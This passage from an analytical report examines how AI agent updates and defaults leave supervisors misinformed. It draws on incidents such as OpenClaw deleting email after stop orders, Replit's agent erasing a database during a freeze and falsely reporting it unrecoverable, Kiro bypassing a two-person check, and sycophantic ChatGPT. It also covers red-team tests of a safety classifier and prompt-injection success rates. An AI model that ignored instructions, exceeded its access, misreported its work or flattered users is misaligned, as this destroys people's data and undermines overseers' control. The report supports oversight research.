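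An employee who uses an unapproved tool can bypass the employer's controls without meaning to. Suppose an employee uses Claude Code through both the company's Enterprise account and a personal Pro account. From 14 August, new sessions on the personal account started in auto mode, while the company account stayed in Manual mode until 28 September. The company's administrator would not have received notices about the personal account, and the company's logs would not normally include sessions on it.

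The 38% may include people whose unapproved tool is a chatbot that can't open any files, so it is not an estimate of how many people run unsupervised agents. In the Melbourne Business School survey, 35% of employees said their organisation's use of AI had increased privacy and compliance risks, while 19% said it had reduced them.

### Training and approval beside a release cycle

The change to Claude Code's default shows how quickly a course or a policy can go out of date. Anthropic extended the new default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan 52 days after its announcement. If a company had reviewed its AI policy on 1 July and again on 1 October, the whole change would have happened between the two reviews. A trainer who accurately taught staff in July that Claude Code asks before editing files would have had to update the lesson for many of them by mid-August.

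Workplace Journal reported that in Henley's 2025 survey, 60% of workers said they would use AI more if someone showed them how, and 24% said their employer did not provide enough support. These answers show demand for help with getting started, but not whether people who have already had training would come back for updates.

Counting releases exaggerates how much training people need, because most releases do not affect supervision. A better measure would be how many days it takes, after a change that does affect supervision, for most users to be able to say correctly what the tool now does. An employer could estimate this by asking a few employees each week after an update what the tool does.

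Slow approval is less of a problem if an employer can delay the change. If a company needs 30 days to assess a new default and the vendor gives seven days' notice, staff will work under an unassessed setting for 23 days. An administrator can prevent this on the company's account by locking the old default centrally, as Claude Code allows, but not on employees' personal accounts.

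## Incidents in which users were wrong about what a tool would do

In two of the best-known accidents with AI agents, the user expected a limit to hold after only typing it into the conversation. The software did not enforce it as it would a default locked by an administrator. Unlike surveys and most experiments, incident reports can link such a belief to real damage.

Accidents usually have several causes, which call for different remedies. In a failure of knowledge, the user is wrong about something important about the tool. In a failure of design, the product makes a harmful action too easy to take or too hard to recover from. In a failure of the model, the model mishandles its instructions despite having what it needs to follow them. Giving users more information directly addresses only failures of knowledge.

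### The agent that was told to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest which messages it would archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting messages anyway, according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced.

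At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut the agent down.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the irreversible loss of more than 200 emails. The command in Yue's screenshot refers to the trash, from which people can usually recover messages for a while, so the permanent loss may have been smaller.

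Yue had good reason to expect the agent to wait. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the conversation and every email the agent has opened. When it fills up, the program replaces the older text with a shorter summary, which can lose details. Suppose the window has room for 400 emails. A test inbox of 50 would never fill it, however often Yue repeated the test, while an inbox of 5,000 could fill it many times. Her weeks of success with a small inbox therefore gave her almost no evidence about how the agent would handle a large one.

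This diagnosis is Yue's own. It fits the way the program works, but it isn't the result of an independent investigation.

### Why a typed instruction is not an enforced limit

Yan opens the study of permission rules with Yue's case to illustrate that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The instruction is part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. It can drop out of that text, or the model can fail to follow it. An enforced limit is a check in ordinary software that runs after the model chooses an action and before the action takes effect.

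OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), documentation dated the day before Willison's post, describes rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) as "soft guidance only". For hard limits, it points to OpenClaw's tool restrictions, command approvals, and options for isolating the agent from the rest of the computer.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, from later in the year, explains how approvals work. When the agent requests a command, the machine that would run it checks it against a local settings file, which may allow the command, forbid it or require the user's consent. If the program needs consent but cannot reach the user, it refuses by default. Compaction does not affect this process because the settings file is not part of the conversation.

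An enforced limit can still permit too much. A rule that allows an email program by name, like the broad Python rules in Claude Code, would let an agent delete every message in the inbox when it should only search them. A safer rule would allow only the search command, and read-only access to the email account would be safer still.

OpenClaw did not require approval for commands on the user's own machine unless the user had configured it to. A later version of its security documentation describes this default as intentional for people who run the agent as a personal assistant. Yue has not published her settings, so it is unclear which enforced limits, if any, she had in place.

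When Yue asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent apologised and promised to record her request as a permanent rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the memory file it used for this survives compaction. The rule is therefore less likely to be lost, but the model may still fail to follow it.

### An emergency stop with a vocabulary

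Separately, OpenClaw had a working emergency stop, but none of Yue's stop messages was in a form that would trigger it. The documentation told users to send "/stop" as a message on its own. The program also recognised six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the entire message, and even an exclamation mark after it could prevent a match.

The developers soon changed the code. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and about a dozen other phrases, but its automated tests still listed "do not do that" as a message that should not stop a run. By release 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), that phrase also stopped a run, as did stop words in several other languages.

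Better knowledge could therefore have led Yue to require approval for each command from the start, or to send the one word the program recognised during the run, although nobody has tested whether that word would have ended her particular run. Tom's Hardware reports that Yue called the accident a rookie mistake and blamed complacency.

But a stop control that works only with certain words is also badly designed, since people who need it are in a hurry and will not look up the list. It is harder to judge how far the model was at fault, because OpenClaw can hold new messages in a queue while the agent is working. The model may have read Yue's orders and carried on, or it may not have received them in time.

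The tool behaved differently than Yue expected because the task had grown, not because of a product update. Someone who relies on experience with a tool can make the same mistake after an update or a change in their own work.

### A freeze that Replit could not enforce

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions of what they want. According to TechTarget, he began posting about the project on 13 July and reported serious trouble on 17 July, including invented data and false reports about tests. In an 18 July post reproduced by The Stack, he said the agent had deleted the entire database.

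SaaStr later published its own account. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing, including eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty.

The account makes it possible to separate three things that Lemkin or the company had wrong at some point:

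| Belief | What was true | Would knowing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would respect a declared freeze | Replit had no means of enforcing one | Partly: Lemkin could have stopped using the agent or moved the data first |
| The test version of the application had its own database | The test and live versions shared one | Yes: a copy of the data would have removed most of the danger |
| The data was gone, as the agent said | Replit could restore an earlier state | Yes: Lemkin tried the restore anyway and recovered the data |

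Lemkin must have begun to doubt before the end that the agent was obeying the freeze, since he had given it the same order eleven times. The belief that the two databases were separate was more dangerous because nothing in daily use contradicted it. SaaStr admits it had never considered that they might be the same.

The model's part in the failure is clearer here than in Yue's case. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's statement that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The agent could evidently still refer to the freeze after the deletion, so there is no sign that it had lost the instruction. Wang and colleagues compare a typed prohibition to a request that the agent weighs against other requests. On that view, repeating the prohibition in capitals may give it more weight but does not block the action.

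Replit's design allowed the mistake to reach live data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. Masad announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better restore functions and a mode in which the agent could only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

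The agent made the false statement about recovery because it had no access to Replit's documentation, which already described the restore function. It still answered with confidence. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult this documentation. A user who asks an agent about its own product may therefore get a guess, and in this case the guess nearly led the company using the agent to give up on data it could recover.

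As with OpenClaw, a recent update did not cause the user's mistake. But the repair changed what users needed to know. The belief that test and live data were separate was wrong in mid-July and became correct for each application when Replit moved it to the new arrangement, so during the transition it could be true for one customer and false for another on the same day.

### Flattery by update

In both of these accidents the product had stayed the same, but in late April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT by updating GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. The company completed the rollout on 25 April. That weekend, users shared conversations in which ChatGPT praised poor ideas and agreed with troubling claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on 27 April, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

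OpenAI had changed how it trained ChatGPT's model, but users had reason to think that the chatbot's praise still meant about as much as it had a week earlier. In a review published on 2 May, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It made no special announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. It later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information.

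Users noticed within days because some of the answers were absurd and people could compare them in public. A mild increase in praise would have been much harder to notice. If the model called someone's business plan "strong" instead of "promising", that person had no obvious reason to suspect the model. The speed of the public reaction is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a user would have noticed alone.

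A warning that the new version agreed too readily would have helped people discount its praise. OpenAI could not have given that warning on 25 April because it had not recognised the problem. Even better release notes cannot report an unintended change in behaviour until the company finds it. This was mainly a failure of the model and its testing, and users did not know about the problem because OpenAI did not know about it either.

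The harm also differed from that in the agent cases. ChatGPT gave advice and didn't delete anything, so any damage depended on what people did with the advice.

### Seven weeks of changes to Claude Code

A longer episode involved Claude Code in the spring of 2026, before Anthropic made auto mode the default. Users complained that the agent had become forgetful and careless. On 23 April, Anthropic published a review that traced the complaints to three separate changes:

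| Change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A fault made the program keep discarding the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Anthropic instructed the model to write less, which also lowered the quality of its code | 16 April | 20 April |

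At least one of the changes was in effect on almost every day from 4 March to 20 April. They reached different users at different times, so one developer might have had problems for a week while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic did not at first reproduce what users were describing, either in its own use of the tool or in its evaluations.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model, for example to save computing power. Anthropic denied ever doing so, and customers who used the model through the company's programming interface were unaffected. Users were correct that quality had dropped, but often misidentified the reason. This closely fits Hatherley's idea of update opacity, since people could see that the results had changed but could not say why.

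A developer who blamed the model might have switched to an older one and kept the lower effort setting, while someone who knew about the setting could have raised it in a few seconds. Users affected by the fault in idle sessions would have benefited from knowing that a fresh session worked better than an old one, but Anthropic had to find the fault before it could tell anyone.

Neither complaints like these nor a company's assurance that it has changed nothing on purpose can establish whether a model has changed, as the votes on Chatbot Arena showed for complaints. A developer who reran the same ten old tasks every week would have had better evidence than either, though the results would not have explained any change.

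A developer who had learnt before March to skim the agent's code, because it was usually right, would have let more errors through while the quality was lower. This is an inference, because Anthropic's review explains why the code got worse but does not measure how many extra errors reached finished products.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of operators not knowing what their automation would do, because aviation authorities investigate crashes independently and at length, whereas technology companies usually investigate their own incidents. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

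Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots raised it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise a familiar fault in the tail's stabiliser and follow the existing procedure.

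The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in 2019. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the wrongful activation of MCAS but not the other effects of a failed sensor. In the accidents, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first. The crew in the first accident had never heard of MCAS, whereas the pilots in the studies of mode confusion had at least learnt the modes.

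A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had early evidence against its assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

Part of the MCAS story resembles a poorly announced update. During development, Boeing extended the system to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Federal Aviation Administration officials who decided what pilots' manuals and training had to include still knew only of the earlier, narrower version when they agreed to leave MCAS out.

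The evidence is mixed on whether the pilots would have lived if Boeing had told them about MCAS. The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit they switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, and landed safely.

By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to respond to a malfunction. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing about MCAS would have improved a crew's chances, but it was neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for recovering the plane.

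Boeing eventually redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once in each event, and regulators required simulator training for pilots. Pilots are far better trained than most people who use AI agents, and they had seconds to respond, so the case is weak evidence of how often office workers will miss a changed setting. The more useful lesson is that a company has to test its assumption that the person in charge will step in, under realistic conditions that include the other alarms and distractions that come with the fault.

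### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues built a taxonomy from a much larger set of cases, drawn from two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched 3,754 records, checked 950 candidates against press reports and kept 695 in which something had gone wrong between a deployed system and the people who used or encountered it.

They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, called modes, and one incident could belong to several. They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 of them, a person took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system took the lead and the person delegated, approved or observed. Eight of the modes bear most directly on supervision:

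| Failure mode | All incidents | High autonomy | A high-autonomy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | Asked to find cheap eggs, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | An agent reversed the logic of a login check, and more than 170 applications shipped with the flaw |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | Replit's agent ignored the freeze |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | A Cursor agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
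| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a two-person check |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | OpenClaw kept deleting Yue's email |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent erased a drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | A user could not see which files Claude Cowork was removing until 15 years of family photographs had disappeared |

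These categories describe where the interaction broke down. They do not separate failures of user knowledge, product design and the model, and the largest category mixes all three. Wang and colleagues define a boundary violation by what users understood they had delegated. In the egg case, the user may not have known that Operator could pay without asking, OpenAI may have made paying too easy, and the model made a purchase when the user had asked only for information.

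The Cursor case shows why it matters when a user learns what a tool can do. The agent was using an access token that the company's hosting provider had issued for managing web addresses. The token could also be used to delete live data, and nothing made this obvious. A user who knew this beforehand could have withheld the token, but one who learnt it by watching the screen had only nine seconds to intervene.

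To predict what Kiro could do at Amazon, users needed to understand the company's rules as well as the tool. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro was working with the access of an engineer who could bypass that requirement. It deleted and recreated part of a service in mainland China, which then stayed offline for about 13 hours. A manager who thought the two-person rule covered every change would have misjudged what the agent could do without a second person's approval.

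Old permissions also caused problems in less autonomous tools. Some GitHub users made their code projects private, but Microsoft's Copilot could still retrieve stored copies from more than 20,000 of them. The owners had changed the setting themselves and could reasonably assume it applied everywhere.

Wang and colleagues conclude from cases like these that how a company deploys an agent shapes a failure more than the model's competence does. If Operator had only been able to report prices, the same misreading would have produced a list of egg prices. They add that approval steps can also fail, because an agent may skip them or inherit someone else's permission, and people may approve without looking.

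The argument is persuasive for the individual cases, but the collection cannot prove it in general. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so comparing them by autonomy partly means comparing old systems with new ones. Testing the claim would require running the same model on the same task under different permissions.

### What incident files can and cannot count

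These figures don't show how often failures occur, because the files don't record how many sessions the 242 high-autonomy incidents came from. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each failure is. Rates have to come from studies such as the experiment in which Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The collections also omit incidents that meet their own criteria. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which suggests that the categories are adequate, but the counts are less reliable.

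Comparing the two collections gives a rough idea of how many incidents both miss. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, with six in both, for a total of 30 different incidents. If the collections had picked incidents independently, the expected total would be about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6), with about 23 in neither. Both rely on press reports and so tend to include the same stories, which means the true number is probably higher, even before counting accidents that never reached the press.

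The press favors incidents that make a good story. Fortune (2026) described Yue as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, and her job was a large part of the reason. If an accountant's agent had deleted the same number of emails, the incident might not have made the news. Companies also catch some failures internally without disclosing them, and a user who never notices a wrong figure can't report it. Collections of reported incidents therefore overrepresent sudden, visible losses and underrepresent the slow errors that an outdated understanding might cause.

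The taxonomy has no category for incidents in which an update had made the user's knowledge of the tool wrong. The closest category, behavioural drift, covers systems that change through repeated interaction, such as a vending agent that customers gradually talked into giving away its stock. Wang and colleagues ask that the collections record how autonomous the agent was, how many actions followed the last human input, and whether anyone could undo the result. To trace the effect of updates, an incident report would also need the product's version, the date of the last relevant change, and what the user had seen about that change.

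## Rules and product measures meant to keep supervisors informed

A company that changes an agent can tell users about the change, let customers keep the old version, or build the new version so that users' habits still work. Regulators can require some of these measures. No one appears to have tested any of them on people supervising a changed agent, so the case for each depends on reasoning about how it would work and on experiments with simpler tools.

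### Notices and change logs

Notices and change logs are meant to tell users about changes. A change log helps only users who look for it, while a notice appears without their having to look. Neither helps much unless it explains what the change will do. Someone who has never heard of auto mode will learn little from "Auto mode is now the default", but can understand from "Claude will no longer stop before it edits your files" that they shouldn't leave their desk.

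The experiments suggest that notices may do little if they only announce a new version. In the face-recognition study, people who believed the model had changed did almost no extra checking. Companies also can't give notice of changes they have missed, as happened with ChatGPT's flattery.

### Fixed versions and administrator control

Customers can prevent a tool from changing by keeping a fixed version, a practice called pinning. They can also pin some permission settings, such as the mode in which Claude Code starts, and Anthropic lets administrators turn off auto mode. Software enforces these settings, so they work even if no employee reads a notice.

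But pinning a setting keeps only part of the product from changing. A team that pinned Manual mode in July kept its permission prompts, but in November Anthropic let mods make their own tool calls without them. A pinned model may not last either. Anthropic moved users who had saved Fable 5.1 to its successor.

Ferrario and Hatherley reject a general halt to updates because a frozen system can become unsuited to its surroundings. In their stroke example, the hospital's scanners changed, so a frozen model would have had to read images unlike those it was trained on, and the doctors' knowledge of when to trust it could still have become outdated. Keeping a site on a fixed version can also make its copy of the system behave differently from another site's, which is awkward for a doctor who works at both.

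Pinning could still reduce the time people spend with outdated knowledge. If a tool has six updates in half a year and users need two weeks to relearn it after each, they spend 12 weeks partly wrong about it. A team that skips the first five updates and needs four weeks to relearn the tool after the sixth spends only four weeks partly wrong. It is unknown whether one large change is easier to learn than six small ones.

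A well-informed administrator can choose settings for many users, and can loosen them as well as tighten them. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Employees in that position depend on their employer to explain the change.

### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Developers can also try to keep users' knowledge accurate through an update, even if nobody reads about it. Bansal and colleagues do this by adding a penalty for new errors when they train the new version:

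L_c = L + λ_c · D

D(x, y, h₁, h₂) = 1(h₁(x) = y) · L(x, y, h₂)

Here y is the correct answer for training case x, and h₁ and h₂ are the old and new versions. L is the usual training penalty, which rises as the new version gives less probability to the correct answer. The term 1(h₁(x) = y) equals 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise, so D, which Bansal and colleagues call dissonance, adds a penalty only where the old version was right. The developer chooses D's weight, λ_c.

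Suppose the new version gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, which makes L about 0.51, and the developer has set λ_c to 2. The total penalty is 0.51 if the old version got the case wrong, and 0.51 + 2 × 0.51, or 1.53, if it got the case right. Training therefore puts three times as much weight on cases the old version got right, where users may already rely on the model.

Bansal and colleagues tried different weights on their reoffending, loan and hospital models. As they raised the weight, compatibility improved at first with little loss of predictive performance. Beyond roughly the middle of the range, further gains in compatibility reduced performance noticeably more. Two other penalties, which pushed the new model's probabilities towards the old one's, did worse because they matched the new model's confidence to that of a less accurate model.

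In the Marvin game, workers did better after an update that introduced no new errors, which supports the aim of this method. But the researchers wrote Marvin's errors by hand, so they did not test whether this kind of training helps people.

Applying the method to agents is also difficult. It requires a correct answer for each training case, but two different plans for the same trip may both be acceptable. The method also does not cover permissions. An update that changed only the rules for when the agent asks for approval would have a perfect compatibility score.

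The alternative is to retrain users. Bansal and colleagues think this is often impractical because updates are frequent, one update can change many cases, and developers often cannot summarise the differences in a way people can understand. They see retraining and compatible updates as complementary, since a more compatible update leaves less to explain.

### Announcing only the changes that matter

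Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding which changes to announce. The provider first lists the properties that matter for correct use, such as accuracy, stability and performance for particular groups, and decides how to measure each. After every update, it compares the new measurements with those from when the system was first deployed:

If Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update.

The measurements at deployment are m(t₀), and those after update i are m(tᵢ). Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. One simple choice for Δ is to add up the absolute differences. With invented numbers for the stroke system, the calculation might look like this:

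| Measurement | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 whom it recommends transferring | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Share of borderline cases in which its recommendation flips | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the provider would have to disclose this update, even though accuracy has improved and the system is still within its approved limits. An update that took the system outside those limits would call for a stronger response, such as returning to the old version or doing a new assessment.

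Different people would receive different information:

- Doctors would see a short banner in the triage software, saying that "transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". One click would show which recommendations had changed, for whom and in which direction.
- The hospital's risk managers would receive a structured summary.
- Auditors would get the full record, including test results and the reason for the update.

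The hospital and the relevant users would also acknowledge the disclosure, so that a later investigation could establish who had known about the change.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that announcing every change would defeat the purpose, because the important changes would get lost among the trivial ones. Claude Code had 26 releases in October, and a user who had to dismiss a banner for each would probably soon dismiss them unread, as people do with permission prompts. Users could also click acknowledgements without reading them, so a click proves only that a message reached someone, not that they understood it.

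The rule can detect only what the provider measures. If the provider in the example had tracked accuracy alone, the total would have been 0.01 and the doctors would not have been notified. The provider also has some reason to set a high threshold, because warnings may worry customers. Ferrario and Hatherley would require the provider to document each decision not to disclose, so that others could review it.

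Using the original deployment as the baseline for every update catches small changes that add up to a large one. But once the system has passed the threshold, even a trivial update triggers another notice unless the measurements move back. The provider could avoid this by resetting the baseline after each disclosure.

Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the rule or the banner with users, and they ask for research on how different forms of disclosure affect reliance. Their method suits gradual changes in a model's output, but a vendor does not need a distance measure to know that a change from manual approval to auto mode affects supervision.

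### What European and American law requires

The EU AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them professionally. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) weakened one of the duties most relevant to supervisors and postponed the others.

| Subject | What the Act requires | When it applies |
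|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Providers and deployers take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025; in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Instructions for use | Providers of high-risk systems explain capabilities, limits and planned changes | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight | Providers make high-risk systems possible to oversee; deployers assign competent people | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
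| Substantial modification | High-risk systems undergo a new assessment after certain changes | In practice, once the high-risk requirements apply |

The earlier date applies to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit, and the later date applies to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

The AI literacy duty is the only one of these duties that applies to all AI systems and is already in force. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission proposed removing the duty, but lawmakers kept a softer version that requires organisations to support the development of AI literacy but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The article does not mention product updates. A company that taught its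 staff about Claude Code in July and never told them about the new default could probably argue that it had complied.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for high-risk systems must describe changes that the provider planned before the first assessment, as well as necessary maintenance, including software updates. The instructions must also be correct, so a provider presumably has to revise them when the system changes. But they are addressed to the deploying organisation, and the article does not require an alert to the person at the screen.

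The oversight rules come closest to requiring up-to-date knowledge. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a system, to monitor it, to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and to stop it safely. People must be able to oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use, so there is a good argument that the provider's duty continues after each update. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks contain little about whether a person can realistically meet these demands at every decision.

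A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Such a change triggers a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance do not count. Ferrario and Hatherley list unplanned changes to the human oversight workflow among those that can qualify. A high-risk recruitment agent might therefore need reassessment if its maker made an unplanned switch from manual approval to automated review. But the test misses the stroke update, because that update changed what doctors should expect without affecting compliance.

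The Act's high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives providers that want to stay outside the rules a reason to describe later updates as minor.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the Omnibus from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the reform mainly bought time without fixing this.

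The US Food and Drug Administration has a comparable way of handling changes to AI medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the manufacturer sets out which changes it expects to make and how it will make them while keeping the device safe and effective. The agency's framework also includes monitoring the device in real use. For the stroke system, a plan might allow retraining after a scanner upgrade as long as the new version passed specified tests.

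Such a plan is useful because it lets regulators examine a type of change before it reaches patients. It is mainly a check on whether the new version is safe enough to release, not on whether a particular doctor knows how it differs from the old one.

### The everyday agents these rules miss

The European Commission says that the EU AI Act's general rules for AI systems and models apply to AI agents, and that agents are not a separate category. Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends on its use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main high-risk areas as recruitment and workforce management, credit, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice.

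The high-risk rules would generally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that edits ordinary software, sorts email, books travel or updates a sales spreadsheet, even though such an agent could delete a database or send a confidential file to the wrong person. The FDA's plans cover only medical devices. The rules that deal most directly with oversight and change therefore don't cover most of the agents described so far, including Claude Code, OpenClaw and Replit's agent in their usual roles.

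A company that uses a general agent to screen applicants may also turn it into a high-risk system, and can then take on a provider's duties itself. The original vendor normally has to tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system fails, unless the vendor has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Private users have even less protection. As Addleshaw Goddard explains, people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. The literacy duty covers an organisation's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, so it does not require OpenAI or Anthropic to educate their customers. Since August 2026, users must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but that notice does not cover changes to the system.

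### Letting a second model approve

Automated review makes supervision depend less on what the user knows, because the second model checks a command the same way whether or not the user has read the latest instructions. It can therefore prevent harm even after other safeguards have failed. In Anthropic's test, its classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers refused 13.6%. At those rates, the testers would let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier (86.4% versus 11%).

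Automated review can also act when the user is away. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked this. In another case, Claude was asked only for read access to billing information but tried to get a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked that too.

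The main objection is that automated review misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so its compatibility with the old version was about 0.98. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of how much the classifier misses in ordinary use.

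Most of the published evidence also comes from companies that sell the reviewers. Anthropic paid another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file try to take control of an agent. The firm made 720 attempts against each model:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
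| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic presents the zero as a success for auto mode, but its models had already resisted almost every attack without it, so the classifier had few left to block. The Codex result is better evidence that automated review works, because successful attacks fell from about 137 to 42, though this result predates OpenAI's newer reviewer.

Gomes and McPeak tested Cursor's reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from the company's own work, along with artificial dangerous cases. They report that users are interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats in this mode. They give no figure for missed dangers, so the low interruption rate could mean that the reviewer is either accurate or lenient.

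Automated review also requires users to learn which actions the reviewer never checks, which it allows and which it always refuses. For example, Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. These limits can change, as they did when Anthropic began to allow pushes to the main branch. Even Cursor's team had to relabel its test cases whenever it changed the reviewer's policy, because the old labels reflected an outdated idea of what counted as risky.

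Users also get fewer opportunities to learn. When either company's reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task without consulting the user. This saves time, but the user may never find out what the agent tried to do. Gomes and McPeak found cases that their reviewer allowed six times and blocked four times. They took this as a sign that the instructions were unclear and tightened the wording, but a user who saw only one approval could not have known that the reviewer sometimes blocked the same action.

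The available evidence suggests that automated review is a better check on rare destructive commands than a tired person is. Its advantage is less clear when the right decision depends on the user's wishes. Automated review can flag the deletion of a live database as dangerous, but it can't determine whether a particular user wants a $25 airport lounge pass.

### Friction, training and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve people's ability to supervise. They accept automated checks for matters that need no human judgement, but would add what they call strategic friction, to make it harder for people to approve important actions without thinking.

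If an agent is preparing invoices, the user might have to write down the expected total before seeing the agent's figure, so that the figure doesn't influence the user's estimate. Before a consequential action, the program might ask the user what assumption the approval rests on. If the user answers "it will show me the email before sending it," the program could correct that belief if it is wrong. Other proposals let users choose whether to see the AI's suggestion, or group related actions so that users can judge them together.

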